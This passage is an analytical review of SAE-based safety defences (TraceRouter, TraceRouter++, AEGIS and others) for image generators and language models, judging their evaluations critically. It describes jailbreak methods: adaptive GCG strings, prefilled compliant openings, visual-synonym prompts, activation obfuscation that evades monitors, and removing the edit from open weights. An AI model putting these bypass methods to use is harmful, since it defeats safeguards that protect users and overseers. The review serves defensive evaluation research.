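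FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. If the network gave only one number per picture, FID would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For example, pictures with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 would have an FID of 2 against a reference set with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an FID of 4 against one with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.

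FID scores are therefore comparable only when they use the same reference set. TraceRouter++ uses the original model's pictures, but the original TraceRouter paper does not name its reference. Small samples also tend to inflate FID, and neither paper gives the number of pictures used. The original TraceRouter has an FID of 16.24 in the first paper and 8.95 in the second, so something in the measurement evidently changed. Within the second paper, TraceRouter++ improves FID only from 8.95 to 8.62. Comparing 8.62 with the first paper's 16.24 would wrongly suggest that it halved the distortion.

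The FID scale can shift widely between papers. *AEGIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of 68.58 on 1,000 COCO prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with no defence.

Shi and colleagues also subtract each defended picture from the original, pixel by pixel. In their examples, TraceRouter++ mostly changes the sensitive regions, while older methods also disturb the background. These comparisons provide useful evidence that CLIP scores cannot, but they cover only selected pictures, and the paper gives no average over a test set.

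### FLUX.1 Dev, AltDiffusion and Show-o2

Shi and colleagues also test three generators with different designs. FLUX.1 Dev is a newer model that replaces the usual denoiser with a transformer, AltDiffusion accepts prompts in several languages, and Show-o2 combines image understanding and generation. The first paper counts the body parts that a nudity detector finds in pictures generated from I2P prompts, while the second reports defence success rates (DSR).

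| Model | Detections, TraceRouter | CLIP score, TraceRouter | DSR, undefended | DSR, SNCE | DSR, TraceRouter++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev | 275 → 68 | 26.44 → 25.37 | 70.4% | 80.2% | 93.5% |
| AltDiffusion | 247 → 71 | 30.54 → 30.37 | 73.5% | 82.6% | 92.6% |
| Show-o2 | 134 → 60 | 28.87 → 28.85 | 85.6% | 89.7% | 94.1% |

The detection counts include armpits, bellies and feet. Armpits alone make up 186 of the detections on FLUX, so much of the reported drop concerns pictures that few people would call nude. TraceRouter reduces detections of breasts, genitals and buttocks from 49 to 16 on FLUX (67%), from 128 to 39 on AltDiffusion (70%) and from 25 to 14 on Show-o2 (44%).

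FLUX also loses the most CLIP score, 1.07 points with TraceRouter and 0.9 with TraceRouter++. The other two models lose at most 0.3. TraceRouter++ beats SNCE in both safety and CLIP score on all three models, which is better evidence for the newer method than the narrow gap on Stable Diffusion's nudity prompts.

Shi and colleagues do not specify where the path lies in these models. FLUX uses two text encoders, CLIP and the larger T5. If the defence altered only CLIP, the image network would still receive an unaltered description from T5. The large drop in nudity suggests that the path extends beyond CLIP. The argument about reusing a path from Stable Diffusion therefore doesn't carry over to FLUX.

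In the first paper, Shi and colleagues also amplify the path in two of these models, which lowers the defence success rate from 75.6% to 66.6% on FLUX and from 85.6% to 79.4% on Show-o2. This matches the result on Stable Diffusion but is the opposite of what happens in the language models. At least in image generators, the selected coordinates seem to carry prohibited content towards the picture.

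### Sparse autoencoders inside the image network

Other researchers put the SAE in the image network, where activations depend on the denoising step as well as the prompt. In the early steps, the network receives almost pure noise and mostly determines the layout, while later steps add detail. A feature that responds to bare skin may be inactive at the start and strongly active near the end, and an SAE trained on activations from one stage may represent activations from another poorly.

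There are several ways to handle this. Surkov and colleagues avoided it in *One-Step is Enough* (2024) by studying a generator that needs only one step. TIDE, a method for diffusion transformers, takes the step into account when it trains the SAE. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses a single set of features for four blocks of the network and for all denoising steps. To erase a concept c, it encodes the current activation at block b, combines the features it has linked to the concept into a direction r_c, and subtracts that direction from the block's output:

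h_out ← h_out − λ σ_b r_c(b, t)

The factor σ_b converts the direction back to the block's own scale, and λ sets the strength, which is 10 for most concepts and 5 for nudity on I2P. Because r_c depends on the step t, the correction can change as the picture develops. TraceRouter, by contrast, corrects the encoding once for all steps.

SAeUron, an earlier method, holds the features linked to an unwanted concept at chosen values inside the denoiser. Huang and colleagues found that it lowered the rate of nudity from 45% to 11% on I2P, but only from 94% to 64% on adversarial Ring-A-Bell prompts. It also took 11.6 seconds per picture, compared with 3.1 for the undefended model. Using an SAE in the image network evidently does not guarantee protection against adversarial prompts. *PEAK* (2026), a newer SAE-based method, claims strong robustness to them.

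*Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* (2024) suggests one reason adversarial prompts succeed. Earlier erasure methods had deactivated neurons in the denoiser that respond to a concept, and the paper found that adversarial prompts could reactivate them. These neurons were more sensitive to the attacks than other neurons at every denoising step examined.

TraceRouter appears to leave all such neurons in Stable Diffusion intact, so if a prompt gets past the encoder, the denoiser can still draw nudity. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) measures this kind of residual ability by using SAE coordinates from the original model to try to restore an erased concept, then subtracting the recovery rate for random coordinates. If the chosen coordinates restored nudity in 60% of cases and random ones in 10%, the difference would be 50 points. A high recovery rate would be unsurprising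 for an unaltered denoiser.

### Harmless words that produce prohibited pictures

AEGIS is a defence against visual synonyms, which are harmless descriptions whose pictures resemble prohibited ones. For example, "spilled red paint" can produce what looks like a pool of blood. Huang and colleagues require a visual synonym to be closer in the text encoder to a harmless prompt, such as "spilled blue paint", than to an explicit one, such as "a bloody crime":

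cos(E(synonym), E(harmless)) − cos(E(synonym), E(explicit)) ≥ δ

where δ is a chosen positive margin. If the two similarities were 0.9 and 0.5, the difference would be 0.4. The resulting picture must also look more like the explicit prompt's picture than the harmless one's.

To find where the change happens, Huang and colleagues compared the denoiser's activations with those for an anchor prompt, "A photo of a bloody violent scene". In the early steps, activations for the synonyms were about as similar to the anchor's as those for harmless prompts. In the intermediate steps, they became more like those for the explicit prompts. A classifier that selected the most informative layers relied on early layers for explicit prompts but on deep cross-attention layers for synonyms.

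These findings suggest that TraceRouter could miss visual synonyms. It selects features that explicitly harmful prompts activate in the encoder, but a synonym's encoding is close to that of a harmless prompt, so those features may stay mostly inactive. The defence would then treat "spilled red paint" much like "spilled blue paint", and the denoiser could still draw blood from the description of red paint. This is an inference, because Huang and colleagues did not test TraceRouter. They did not test SNCE either, although three of them worked on it.

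Their results for other defences show that acting on the text is a disadvantage, but it can still work. The table gives the share of attempts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 that produced nudity. SafeGuider and AdvUnlearn act on the text encoding, while CAD and AEGIS act on attention heads in the denoiser.

| Defence | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | Visual synonyms | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 94% | 98% | 68.58 |
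| SafeGuider | 7% | 22% | 37% | 68.38 |
| AdvUnlearn | 3% | 1% | 17% | 77.37 |
| CAD | 4% | 6% | 12% | 68.31 |
| AEGIS | 2% | 9% | 3% | 68.99 |

AdvUnlearn fine-tunes the text encoder against adversarial prompts and blocks most visual synonyms, though it lowers picture quality somewhat. SAeUron acts in the denoiser but still lets 70% of them through. Where a defence acts therefore only partly explains how well it works.

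The choice of training prompts also matters. When Huang and colleagues added visual synonyms to AdvUnlearn's training data, its failure rate on the nudity synonyms fell from 17% to zero. Its FID also improved, from 77.37 to 70.24, and its CLIP score rose. They conclude that such gains come with a clear loss of quality, which was true of two other methods they retrained but not of AdvUnlearn.

An engineer could try the same remedy with TraceRouter by including pairs such as "spilled red paint" and "spilled blue paint" when selecting features. But the defence might then weaken red paint in general and degrade a picture of an artist's studio. A defence in the denoiser has the advantage that it can act later, once the partly formed image shows what the paint is becoming.

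AEGIS makes use of this. Huang and colleagues found that about 10% of the attention heads accounted for nearly 70% of the classifier's evidence of unsafe content. At the most important of these heads, AEGIS pushes the output v away from the output a that the anchor prompt produces:

v_new = v − α ω ‖v‖ â

ω = min(1, max(0, cos(v, a) / β))

Here â is the anchor's direction with length one, α is the strength, and β is the similarity at which the push reaches full strength. Suppose v is (3, 4), â is (1, 0), α is 1 and β is 0.5. The similarity is 0.6, so ω is 1 and v becomes (−2, 4). Just removing the anchor's direction from v would give (0, 4). An output at right angles to the anchor, such as (0, 5), does not change, so AEGIS can leave many harmless pictures almost unchanged, whereas TraceRouter alters the path for every prompt.

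A control experiment shows why safety and quality have to be measured together. When Huang and colleagues applied the push to random heads, almost no picture contained nudity, but the pictures were so degraded that the FID rose to 260.

They also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and changes a few tokens to avoid the anchor's direction while keeping the prompt's encoding close to the original. Almost no attempt succeeded. But the attacker optimised only for evasion and closeness to the original prompt, not for producing an unsafe picture. An attack like P4D, aimed at the picture the defended model produces, would be a harder test.

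AEGIS is much less effective on FLUX, where it reduces nudity from 85% to 40% for visual synonyms and from 86% to 48% for Ring-A-Bell prompts. TraceRouter++'s 93.5% on FLUX comes from I2P alone, so its resistance to either kind of attack on that model is unknown.

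## Known failures and the limits of the tests

TraceRouter++ blocks nearly every jailbreak in its main tests on language models, but those tests don't include attacks designed to get past this particular defence. In an appendix, Shi and colleagues report that such attacks succeed about a quarter of the time on LLaMA3-8B and almost half the time on Mistral-7B.

### Attacks optimised against the defended model

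GCG searches for a string of characters that makes a model more likely to comply with a request. In the adaptive version, Shi and colleagues score each candidate string on the model with realignment switched on, so the search keeps strings that work despite realignment. They used the attack's official code and requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, and averaged five runs. The table compares the defence success rates with those from the main tests.

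| Model | Standard GCG, undefended | Standard GCG, TraceRouter++ | Adaptive test, undefended | Adaptive test, TraceRouter++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 88% | 99.0% | 58.4% | 73.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 4% | 99.4% | 4.8% | 52.4% |

The two tests differ in more than the adaptation. An undefended model has no defence to adapt to, so it should score about the same in both, yet undefended LLaMA3-8B blocks 88% of attacks in the non-adaptive test and 58.4% in the adaptive one. The adaptive test must have used a stronger search or harder requests, which probably explains part of the drop from 99.0% to 73.4%. Undefended Mistral-7B scores almost the same in both tests, but it blocks so few attacks that a stronger search could hardly lower its score.

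A fairer measure is how much the defence reduces the attacker's success rate within each test. On LLaMA3-8B, the standard attack succeeds 12% of the time without the defence and 1% with it, a reduction of 92%. In the adaptive test, the rate falls from 41.6% to 26.6%, a reduction of 36%. On Mistral-7B, the reduction is 99% in the standard test and 50% in the adaptive one. The defence still helps against adaptive attacks, but much less than in the main tests. In the adaptive test, LLaMA3-8B without the defence blocks more attacks than Mistral-7B with TraceRouter++.

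Safety training is at least as likely as architecture to explain why the two models differ in robustness to adaptive attacks. Shi and colleagues conclude that this robustness depends on the architecture, but the two models have similar architectures and differ greatly in how well they resist attacks without the added defense.

The adaptive test also leaves out every rival defence. HumorReject and circuit breakers came within about two points of TraceRouter++ on LLaMA3-8B in the main tests, but these results don't show which of the three would do best against an attacker who adapts to it. Shi and colleagues also don't say how long the search ran. A longer search would probably find more successful strings, so 73.4% is better read as the result for one level of effort than as the model's true resistance.

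### Why a search can get around a fixed edit

The defence can work as intended and still fail if an attacker uses a path it didn't trace. As a toy example, suppose a model complies with a harmful request when 0.9a + 0.5b exceeds 3, where coordinate *a* is on the traced path and *b* is not. An ordinary jailbreak produces a = 4 and b = 1, for a total of 4.1. The defence lowers *a* to 1, which reduces the total to 1.4, and the attack fails. Raising *a* no longer helps an attacker who searches against the defended model, so the attacker raises *b* instead. At b = 5 the total is 3.4 and the model complies, although the defence still holds *a* at 1.

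A real model has thousands of coordinates in each layer, which gives the attacker's search many alternatives. The edit is also fixed, so a string that works once will keep working until an engineer changes the defence. The engineer could add the new attacks to the harmful prompts and trace the path again, but the attacker could then search again.

GCG uses gradients to propose changes, then runs the model to see which of them help. The original TraceRouter multiplies each path coordinate by a constant, which changes only the scale or sign of the gradients passing through it. If the quantile map in TraceRouter++ is built directly from samples, however, it rises in steps, and the gradient is zero on the flat part of each step. A gradient-based search would then get no information from the path coordinates, even if a successful string existed. This is known as gradient masking, and it can make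 a defence look stronger than it is.

Shi and colleagues say that the adaptive attack scores its candidates on the edited model, but they do not say whether their implementation smooths out the steps or whether the attack's gradients pass through the edit. The results of 73.4% and 52.4% could therefore be too favourable to the defence. Repeating the test with a gradient-free search would be a useful check.

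### When the attacker writes a compliant opening

Shi and colleagues also describe a failure on LLaMA3-8B at the normal realignment strength. The attacker asked for help illegally accessing confidential data, forced the reply to begin with an agreement, and prohibited common refusal phrases. The model continued from the forced opening and gave harmful instructions. According to them, the model's tendency to continue text it has already begun overrode the fixed-strength edit.

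Such failures are rare in the main tests, where TraceRouter++ blocks 99.4% of the attacks that combine a template with a prefilled opening. Tripling the strength raises this to 100% but also raises the over-refusal rate from 3.5% to 12.4%, a large increase for so small a gain. Extra strength does not help against a prefilled opening without a template, where the success rate is 99.8% at normal strength, 99.2% at double and 99.6% at triple.

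Stronger suppression might be worth its drawbacks against adaptive attacks, where there is much more room for improvement, but Shi and colleagues report no adaptive test at higher strengths.

Raising the strength only for suspicious inputs would require a detector, which an attacker could also target.

### Detectors that read activations

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) describes attacks that produce harmful behaviour while evading monitors, which are programs that read a model's activations and raise an alarm if they look harmful. The attacks worked against monitors built on SAEs, against probes (simple classifiers trained on labelled activations) and against detectors of unusual activations. An attack on one kind of monitor can also defeat another. For example, attacks that evade detectors of unusual activations also get past probes, because they keep the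 activations close to harmless ones.

The researchers also tested whether such activations are rare by letting a defender train a monitor on examples of them. They reasoned that the monitor would quickly learn to cover all the activations if these came from only a few regions of activation space. They concluded that the activations are widespread.

TraceRouter edits activations instead of monitoring them for signs of harm, so the finding applies to it only indirectly. An attacker does not need to avoid detection, which makes the attack easier, but the harmful behaviour has to survive the edit. The finding still casts doubt on the idea behind realignment, because if activations that resemble harmless ones can lead to harmful output, moving the path coordinates into their harmless range does not guarantee a harmless answer.

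### Inserting a whole SAE into the model

SAEs might also protect a model in a way that TraceRouter does not use. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) inserted a ready-made SAE into one layer of a language model, so that all later layers worked from the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. They did not pick out harmful features or change any feature's value. They tested six models with 2 billion to 70 billion parameters, using GCG with 500 search steps on about 218 harmful requests.

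The median attack success rate fell from 55.0% to 19.05% when the attacker optimised each string against the model under attack. A likely reason is that the SAE discards whatever its few active features cannot represent, including some of what the attack string depends on. In one test on Gemma-2-9B, strings optimised on the unmodified model succeeded 0.9% of the time when the model had an SAE averaging 11 active features, and 21.2% of the time when the SAE averaged 310.

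The attack success rates for individual models, shown in the table, are less reassuring. The first column of figures is for the unmodified model, attacked with strings optimised on it, and the other three are for the model with the SAE.

| Model | Unmodified, under attack | With SAE, no string | With SAE, string from unmodified model | With SAE, string optimised on SAE model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
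| Gemma-2-2B | 53.2% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.3% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 74.8% | 33.5% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 49.5% | 26.1% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 43.1% | 10.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 53.2% | 16.1% | 9.6% | 16.1% |

On the Gemma models, the attack works best when the attacker optimises it against the SAE, as expected. On the two LLaMA models, the same attack does worse than no attack. LLaMA-3.1-8B with an SAE complies with 26.1% of unmodified harmful requests, but with only 14.2% once the attacker adds an optimised string. The attacker could leave the string out, so 14.2% understates the model's weakness. The search for a string went badly, but a successful one may still exist.

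If we take the most successful of the three options for each model, median attack success is 25.0% with the SAE and 53.2% for the unmodified models. By this measure, the SAE cuts attack success by about half, so the headline medians, which imply a cut of almost two-thirds, are somewhat too optimistic.

Saiyed and colleagues argue that gradient masking does not explain the improvement, because gradients pass through the SAE. But their own measurements show that the search stagnates. On the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the average similarity between gradients at successive steps rose from 0.50 to 0.80, and the search ended with a loss 31% higher. A longer search might overcome this.

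They did try 1,500 steps on 50 requests. Strings optimised on the unmodified models became no more effective against the SAE models, so they conclude that longer optimisation does not easily defeat the defence. But the important case is a longer search against the SAE model itself, and they report how the strings from that search performed only on the unmodified models. On unmodified LLaMA-3.1-8B, the success rate of these strings rose from 24% to 64%, so the extra steps clearly produced better strings.

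A second attack, BEAST, searches without gradients. Its median success rate fell from 19.35% to 9.7% with the SAE, but this drop is weak evidence for the defence because BEAST was less effective than no attack at all. Against the unmodified models, it succeeded on only 20.4% of attempts, compared with 30.9% for the same requests with no attack.

The side effects are also unclear, because Saiyed and colleagues report no test of general ability. An SAE with 11 active features may discard so much information that the model can no longer write a useful answer to anything, and a nonsensical answer would count as a blocked attack. Inserting the SAE can also weaken refusal. LLaMA-3.1-8B complied with 18.8% of plain harmful requests before the SAE was inserted and 26.1% after.

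The finding most relevant to TraceRouter is that the defence's success depended on the SAE's layer. Attack strings optimised on the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B succeeded against that model 58.8% of the time. They never succeeded with an SAE at layer 7, but succeeded 59.6% of the time with one at layer 23. Late-layer SAEs were similarly weak in Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B. This gives some independent support for starting early, although the edit is very different from TraceRouter's and the attacker did not optimise against it in this test.

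The main result does not support TraceRouter's use of SAEs, because TraceRouter never runs the SAE inside the defended model. If anything, the result suggests another baseline that TraceRouter should beat. Running a whole SAE at the onset layer, without selecting harmful features or tracing a path, might provide part of the same protection.

### The reliability of SAE features

Saiyed and colleagues also cite evidence against relying on SAEs too heavily. Li and colleagues found in 2025 that small changes to an input can manipulate an SAE's features. Gurnee found in 2024 that errors in an SAE's reconstruction can shift a model's behaviour when a researcher feeds the reconstruction back into it.

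TraceRouter avoids the second problem because the running model contains no SAE, but unstable features could still cause trouble earlier, when the engineer chooses which ones to trace. Suppose that feature 12 responds to a request for a weapon in one wording and feature 80 responds to it in another. If the prompts used only the first wording, the method would trace feature 12 and miss feature 80. Tracing from several rewordings of the same prompts and checking how much the resulting paths overlap would show whether this happens.

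### Access to the model

TraceRouter applies its edit through separate code, so anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the edit out. Someone could also use the same tracing and editing tools to weaken a model's refusals. A company that releases a model's weights therefore cannot rely on this kind of defence to control what others do with the model.

The defence makes more sense for a company that hosts a model and controls the code around it. An outside attacker normally cannot see the hosted model's gradients, which GCG needs, so the adaptive test is less directly relevant. The threat remains if the model is also available for download, because an attacker could optimise a string on a private copy and then send it to the hosted version. Keeping the path secret might not prevent this. Shi and colleagues report that the whole preparation takes only about 7 seconds, so an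 attacker could try to recreate the path, although a different SAE or set of prompts could produce a somewhat different one.

Attack strings transfer less well between different models. In tests by Saiyed and colleagues, GCG strings optimised on one unmodified model had a median success rate of 8.75% against another. When both models had SAEs, the median was 2.65%. Neither TraceRouter paper includes this measurement, which would be a better guide to the risk to a hosted service than the adaptive test is.

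### How the judges affect the results

Shi and colleagues have two language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4, judge each text answer separately. If the two labels match, the label normally stands. Three people review the answer if the labels differ, if either label is uncertain, or if the answer mixes a refusal with potentially harmful details. The reviewers do not know which defence produced the answer, and they decide by majority vote.

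This procedure is careful, but it cannot catch many cases where both judges make the same mistake. Shi and colleagues do not report how many answers went to human review or how often the reviewers agreed. If people also checked a random sample of the answers on which both judges agreed, they would get an error rate, which matters when the leading defences differ by less than one percentage point.

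The choice of judge can change a result completely. Saiyed and colleagues also tested their SAE models on 1,500 existing jailbreak prompts and scored the answers in three ways:

| Judge | Average attack success, unmodified | Average attack success, with SAE |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 23.2% | 16.0% |
| WildGuard | 44.8% | 41.4% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 96.0% | 96.9% |

The first two judges are trained classifiers. The third counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no standard refusal phrase, so it also counts harmless replies that don't refuse. The SAE appears to cut attack success by almost a third under the first judge, by less than a tenth under the second, and not at all under the third. The confidence intervals overlap for all three. Published success rates for different defences are therefore comparable only if they come from the same judge.

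Shi and colleagues rely on two automatic classifiers to check pictures, NudeNet for nudity and Q16 for violence. They describe no human review. A picture that a viewer would find violent but Q16 misses counts as a success for the defence.

### Which prompts and models the tests cover

The five repeated runs in TraceRouter++ measure how much the results vary with the random seed, but not how much they would vary with different requests, which is often the larger uncertainty. If an attack was tried on 100 requests and succeeded on one, the defense's true failure rate against that attack could plausibly be as high as 5%. Running the same 100 requests five times would not narrow that range much.

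It is also unclear how new the test prompts were to the defence. Shi and colleagues checked that the harmless prompts they used to fit the maps do not appear in the tests, but they do not report checking the harmful ones. If the same requests or templates were used to select the path, the main results would partly measure performance on material already used to build the defence. The strings in the adaptive test are new, because the search produced them after the defence was in place. A better design would leave whole types of attack out of the preparation, as the CC-Delta study did.

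Most of the models tested date from 2022 to 2024, including Stable Diffusion 1.4 (2022), Mistral-7B (2023) and LLaMA3-8B (2024). The newest, the image generator Show-o2, dates from 2025. The two language models have only 7 billion and 8 billion parameters. Larger models may represent harmful requests differently, and their safety training may leave less for the defence to add. Saiyed and colleagues tested their intervention on a model with 70 billion parameters, so experiments at that size are feasible for academic researchers.

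Every attack on a language model in the two TraceRouter papers is a single request. In a longer conversation, an attacker can divide a harmful task among messages that each look harmless. A reasoning model writes a long intermediate text before it answers, so harmful content may first appear there. An agent, which uses tools to carry out tasks, may do harm through a series of individually ordinary actions. The quantile maps come from a fixed collection of activations and might not suit any of these situations. The 29% delay per request would also be more noticeable for models that write thousands of tokens before answering.

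Both papers come from one core group, so the results still need the broader replication that Shi and colleagues themselves call for. Another team could most usefully start with the experiments on which the two papers conflict, such as those on the starting layer and SAE width. The team would need the SAE weights, the selected coordinates and the suppression factors as well as the code, because small differences in any of them could determine which paper's results it reproduces.
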